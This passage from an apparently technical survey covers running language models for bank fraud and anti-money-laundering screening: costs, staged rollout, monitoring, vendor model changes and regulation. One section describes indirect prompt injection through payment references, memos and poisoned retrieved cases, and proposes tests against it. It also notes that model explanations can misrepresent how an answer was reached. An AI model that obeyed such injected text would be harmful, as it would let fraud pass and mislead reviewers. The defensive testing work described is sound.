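*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, May 2026) reports some of the figures missing from Gabani's 18 sources. Naik and colleagues tuned the software that runs open-weight language models for fraud and anti-money-laundering (AML) work. Their prompts came from synthetic transaction data, and a typical request had about 2,100 input tokens and 72 output tokens. The table shows their main experiment.

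| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 612–650 | 3,600 |
| Time within which 99% of requests finish | 31–38 seconds | 6.4–8.7 seconds |
| Use of the graphics processors (GPUs) | 12% | 78% |
| GPU-hours per 1,000 successful requests | 3.08–3.27 | 0.56 |

Most of the gain came from simple changes, such as having the server handle more requests at once. A limit of 16 simultaneous requests left the processors underused and a limit of 32 exhausted their memory, so the researchers chose 24. Compliance prompts also tend to begin with the same policy text and definitions, which a server can process once and reuse. In a related test, ending each answer as soon as it was complete saved about 125 tokens per request.

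The server can reuse its work on an earlier prompt only up to the point where the new prompt first differs. A bank that retrieves different examples for every payment would therefore gain less from reuse, and it should put the fixed instructions before the examples.

Naik and colleagues do not give a dollar price. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, running their tuned system would cost $1,120 for a million payments, or about $12 for only the 10,890 flagged payments. That is roughly a tenth of a cent per payment, compared with $10 for a human review, so false alarms would cost far more than computing. Long reasoning would narrow that gap, since Qwen3-Next-80B's answers in Tan and colleagues' test were about 75 times as long as the tuned system's.

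Speed is the tighter limit. Even after tuning, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 6.4 to 8.7 seconds, which is too slow when a customer is waiting at a till but acceptable for a review queue.

The sixfold improvement is partly due to a poor baseline, since the processors were idle most of the time before tuning. The paper also gives almost no evidence of accuracy. It counts a request as successful if the format is valid, and the 85% precision and recall it reports for Llama-3.1-8B on one task come from a pilot with four samples.

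### A staged release

In the first stage, the model scores live payments but nobody acts on the scores. Ant International ran its new payment model this way for eight weeks. This stage exposes faults that a test on stored records can miss, such as fields that arrive late or empty, slow responses at busy times and a flag rate far from the one in the test. Once the labels arrive, the bank can repeat its accuracy test on payments made after it chose the prompt. The bank should continue this stage until it has as many frauds as its sample-size calculation requires.

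*How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, by the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau, says that documented alerts and review decisions may shape lawsuits over the financial exploitation of elderly people, including disputes about what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. A flag stored during silent running could raise the same question, even if nobody read it. The bank should therefore decide in advance whether an investigator will see the most alarming scores during silent running, and record the reason.

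The second stage is a limited trial in which staff act on the flags and make every decision themselves. The bank could assign a random 10% of its customers to the new system and leave the rest on the old one. It should assign by customer rather than by payment, because payments from one stolen card could otherwise fall into both groups. Silent running already compares the two systems' accuracy on the same payments, while the trial shows what happens when people use the new one, including how long reviews take, how often reviewers are wrong and how many customers complain.

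A trial has to be large to detect a difference in fraud. If the old process stops 80% of frauds and the new one stops 90%, each group needs about 200 frauds for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 10% of customers in the trial and a base rate of 0.1%, reaching that number takes about 2 million payments across the bank.

In the third stage, the bank extends the system to more customers in steps and allows automatic refusals last, if at all. A small group of customers should stay on the old system for comparison. The bank should write down its stop conditions before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose them to defend a result. The limits below are examples.

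| Signal | Available after | Return to the old system if |
|---|---|---|
| Answer time | minutes | more than 1% of answers miss the time limit |
| Unreadable answers | minutes | their share is double that in silent running |
| Flags per 1,000 payments | hours | there are more than 20, against 10.9 in the test |
| Precision after review | days | it stays below 5% for a week, against 8.3% in the test |
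| Complaints about blocked payments | days to weeks | they are clearly more common than in the comparison group |
| Fraud losses | months | they are clearly higher than in the comparison group |

Naik and colleagues describe a similar review process for new models, prompts and settings. Investigators assess sample answers, a program checks the format and required fields, and several language models grade the text. The team then approves the change or rolls it back, and monitors it after release in silent running or on a small share of live traffic. They acknowledge that language models used as graders can be biased toward longer answers and answers from their own model family. The eventual outcome is a better test of a fraud flag, so these graders are mainly useful for written summaries.

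### Monitoring while labels are late

Early figures from live use overstate recall. Reviewers can confirm a flagged fraud within days, but a missed fraud is usually discovered only when the customer complains. Suppose the model catches 800 of 1,000 frauds, and after a week customers have reported 50 of the 200 it missed. Measured recall is then 800 / 850, or 94%, although the true figure is 80%.

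The bank can avoid this error by comparing groups of payments at the same age. It should compare the March payments, as they looked 30 days after the end of March, with the April payments, as they looked 30 days after the end of April. If April has many more missed frauds, either the model has become worse or customers are reporting fraud faster, and the bank should be able to tell which from the dates of the complaints.

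Daily figures also vary by chance. A bank with 100,000 payments a day would get about 1,089 flags, 90 of them fraudulent. Even if nothing changed, the daily number of flagged frauds would usually lie between about 72 and 108, and precision between 6.6% and 9.9%. An alert triggered when daily precision falls below 7% would therefore go off regularly by chance alone.

A team can track some signals without labels, such as the share of payments flagged, the spread of scores and the number of empty fields. These can reveal a change within hours but not its cause. A new fraud scheme, the Christmas season and a broken data feed can all double the number of flags. The team should check the data first, since mixed-up customer histories alone can make a model flag most payments, as in the SR-Fraud study. If the data are sound, reviewing a sample of flags helps to separate the other two causes, because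 a new scheme produces more confirmed frauds while the season produces mostly false alarms.

Only one of the works on fraud in Gabani's survey dealt directly with changing fraud patterns. Its system uses a detector to flag conversations that differ from earlier ones, and a language model then classifies the change as harmless or not.

### When the model itself changes

A tabular model stays the same until the bank retrains it, but a company that sells access to a language model may replace that model at any time. The replacement may be worse at this task, as newer releases were in the SR-Fraud study. If it raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, the bank in the running example has 4,995 more false alarms and spends another $49,950 on reviews.

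The bank should fix the exact model version in its contract where it can, and treat every new version as a new model. It can run the old and new versions on the same stored payments, count the flags that change, and refit the calibration and threshold before another period of silent running. It should repeat this comparison whenever the prompt, the method of choosing examples or the server software changes. Naik and colleagues log the versions of the data, prompt, model, settings and policy for every evaluation, which lets a team trace a sudden change to its source.

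### Reviewers and fluent explanations

The cost calculations so far assume that every review reaches the right answer. But reviewers may defer to a confidently worded, well-written explanation, and earlier experiments found that such explanations can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. The risk is considerable in fraud work because most flags are false and the language model can generate a plausible reason for each one.

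If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the 9,990 false alarms, the bank blocks about 500 honest customers. At $100 per frozen account, the harm comes to about $50,000. Reviewers can also wrongly clear a flagged payment when the language model's explanation makes it look harmless.

A low overturn rate is a rough warning that reviewers are confirming false positives. With a precision of 8.3%, they should overturn about 92% of flags. If they overturn only 80%, they confirm 2,178 flags even though only 900 of all the flags are frauds, so at least 1,278 of those confirmations are wrong.

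A controlled test gives better evidence. The bank can hide the explanation in a random half of cases and compare the reviewers' accuracy and speed. It can also mix in old cases with known outcomes, attach misleading explanations to them, and count how often reviewers notice. Gabani lists such a study among the missing research. In the nearest experiment in the survey, 750 people saw warnings about phishing emails, some written by language models and some by hand, but they were email users, not professional investigators.

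Asking reviewers to record a first judgement before they see the explanation may reduce the problem. It also takes longer, so the bank should include this step in the trial and measure the extra time.

### Text meant to sway the model

Outsiders control the text in some fields, such as a payment reference or a shop's name, and in a ledger, the suspect may have written the memo. Either can word this text to influence the language model, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. A tabular model that ignores the text is not exposed to this attack.

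Gabani cites a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 frontier models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The competition tested AI agents in general, so these rates may not apply to a fraud classifier. Even a low rate matters if criminals can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts with a 1% success rate have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Retrieved examples give attackers a second way to mislead the model, because misleading text can enter the pool of past cases. One study in the survey reduced the success rate of such an attack from 38% to zero by combining two search methods, but it tested this only on a set of computer security questions.

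Ordinary past payments contain few attacks, so the standard test set will not reveal this weakness. The team should add varied persuasive wording to copies of known frauds, covering every text field, and count how many copies then score below the threshold. It should repeat the test after each version change. The bank can also limit the damage by leaving out text fields that do not improve detection and never letting the language model release a payment that another model scores as highly suspicious.

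### American supervision

For 15 years, the main American guidance on bank models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes sound practice as testing a model on data from outside its training sample and from later periods, validating it before first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it afterwards. The same principles apply to purchased models. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

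A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In a two-stage system, the guidance would therefore cover an XGBoost model that scores every payment but not the language model used in the second stage. The bank has to determine the controls for the language model through its own risk management.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed part of this gap on 4 November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework for OCC examiners, with "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and fraud detection is among the uses it lists. Its controls depend more on the consequences of a failure than on technical sophistication, so a system that issues automatic refusals would need stronger safeguards than one that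 drafts an investigator's notes.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may look at whether a bank documents what the system can do and when a person must review or suspend it, reassesses it after a material change, and tests its plans for shutting it down and recovering. They may also look at whether monitoring covers rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The law firm says the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Neither the framework nor the April guidance therefore gives a wrongly flagged customer a new right, though existing consumer law still applies.

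State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Four federal agencies have also proposed new guidance on outside suppliers, which would matter to a bank that gets its language model from one (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

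### European rules and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act treats the evaluation of a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, with duties that include accuracy testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a payment classifier used only for that purpose does not fall into the credit-scoring category. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). For credit scoring and the other uses in the same annex, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

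Whether the fraud exception applies depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open for consultation in May. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* confirms that they apply the exception to credit scoring, but the law firm William Fry points out that they contain no such exception for pricing life and health insurance. An insurance pricing system remains high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud, unless the fraud function is a separate system with its own purpose. A bank that reused its fraud score to decide who gets a loan would probably lose the exception.

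Data protection law applies regardless of the AI Act's categories. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it. The regulation's preamble includes fraud monitoring among the purposes a law may authorise. If the decision is based on consent or a contract, the customer can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A frozen account is more likely to count as a significant effect than one declined purchase.

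Having a person nominally review the model's decisions may not be enough to avoid these rules. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. If reviewers confirm almost everything the model flags, a customer could make the same argument about a fraud score. The bank's measurements of reviewers' over-reliance on the model would then be legal evidence as well as a quality check.

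### Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions in more situations than EU law does, but banks must still tell customers about significant decisions made this way and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, in effect since May 2024, call for independent validation and continuing performance checks. They apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

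Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 principles on AI in finance, customers should be able to ask about an automated decision, appeal it and request a review. In November 2025 the authority proposed broader guidelines that cover generative AI and call for testing, human oversight and monitoring in proportion to the risk.

In its 2019 principles on AI, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority calls for rigorous validation before launch and regular reviews afterwards. In its August 2024 circular on customer-facing applications of generative AI, it tells banks to keep a person involved during the early stages and to let customers opt out or, where that is not possible, request a review of the decision. A fraud classifier that only ranks cases for investigators may fall outside the circular, but one that blocks payments and sends customers the reasons would be much harder to exclude.
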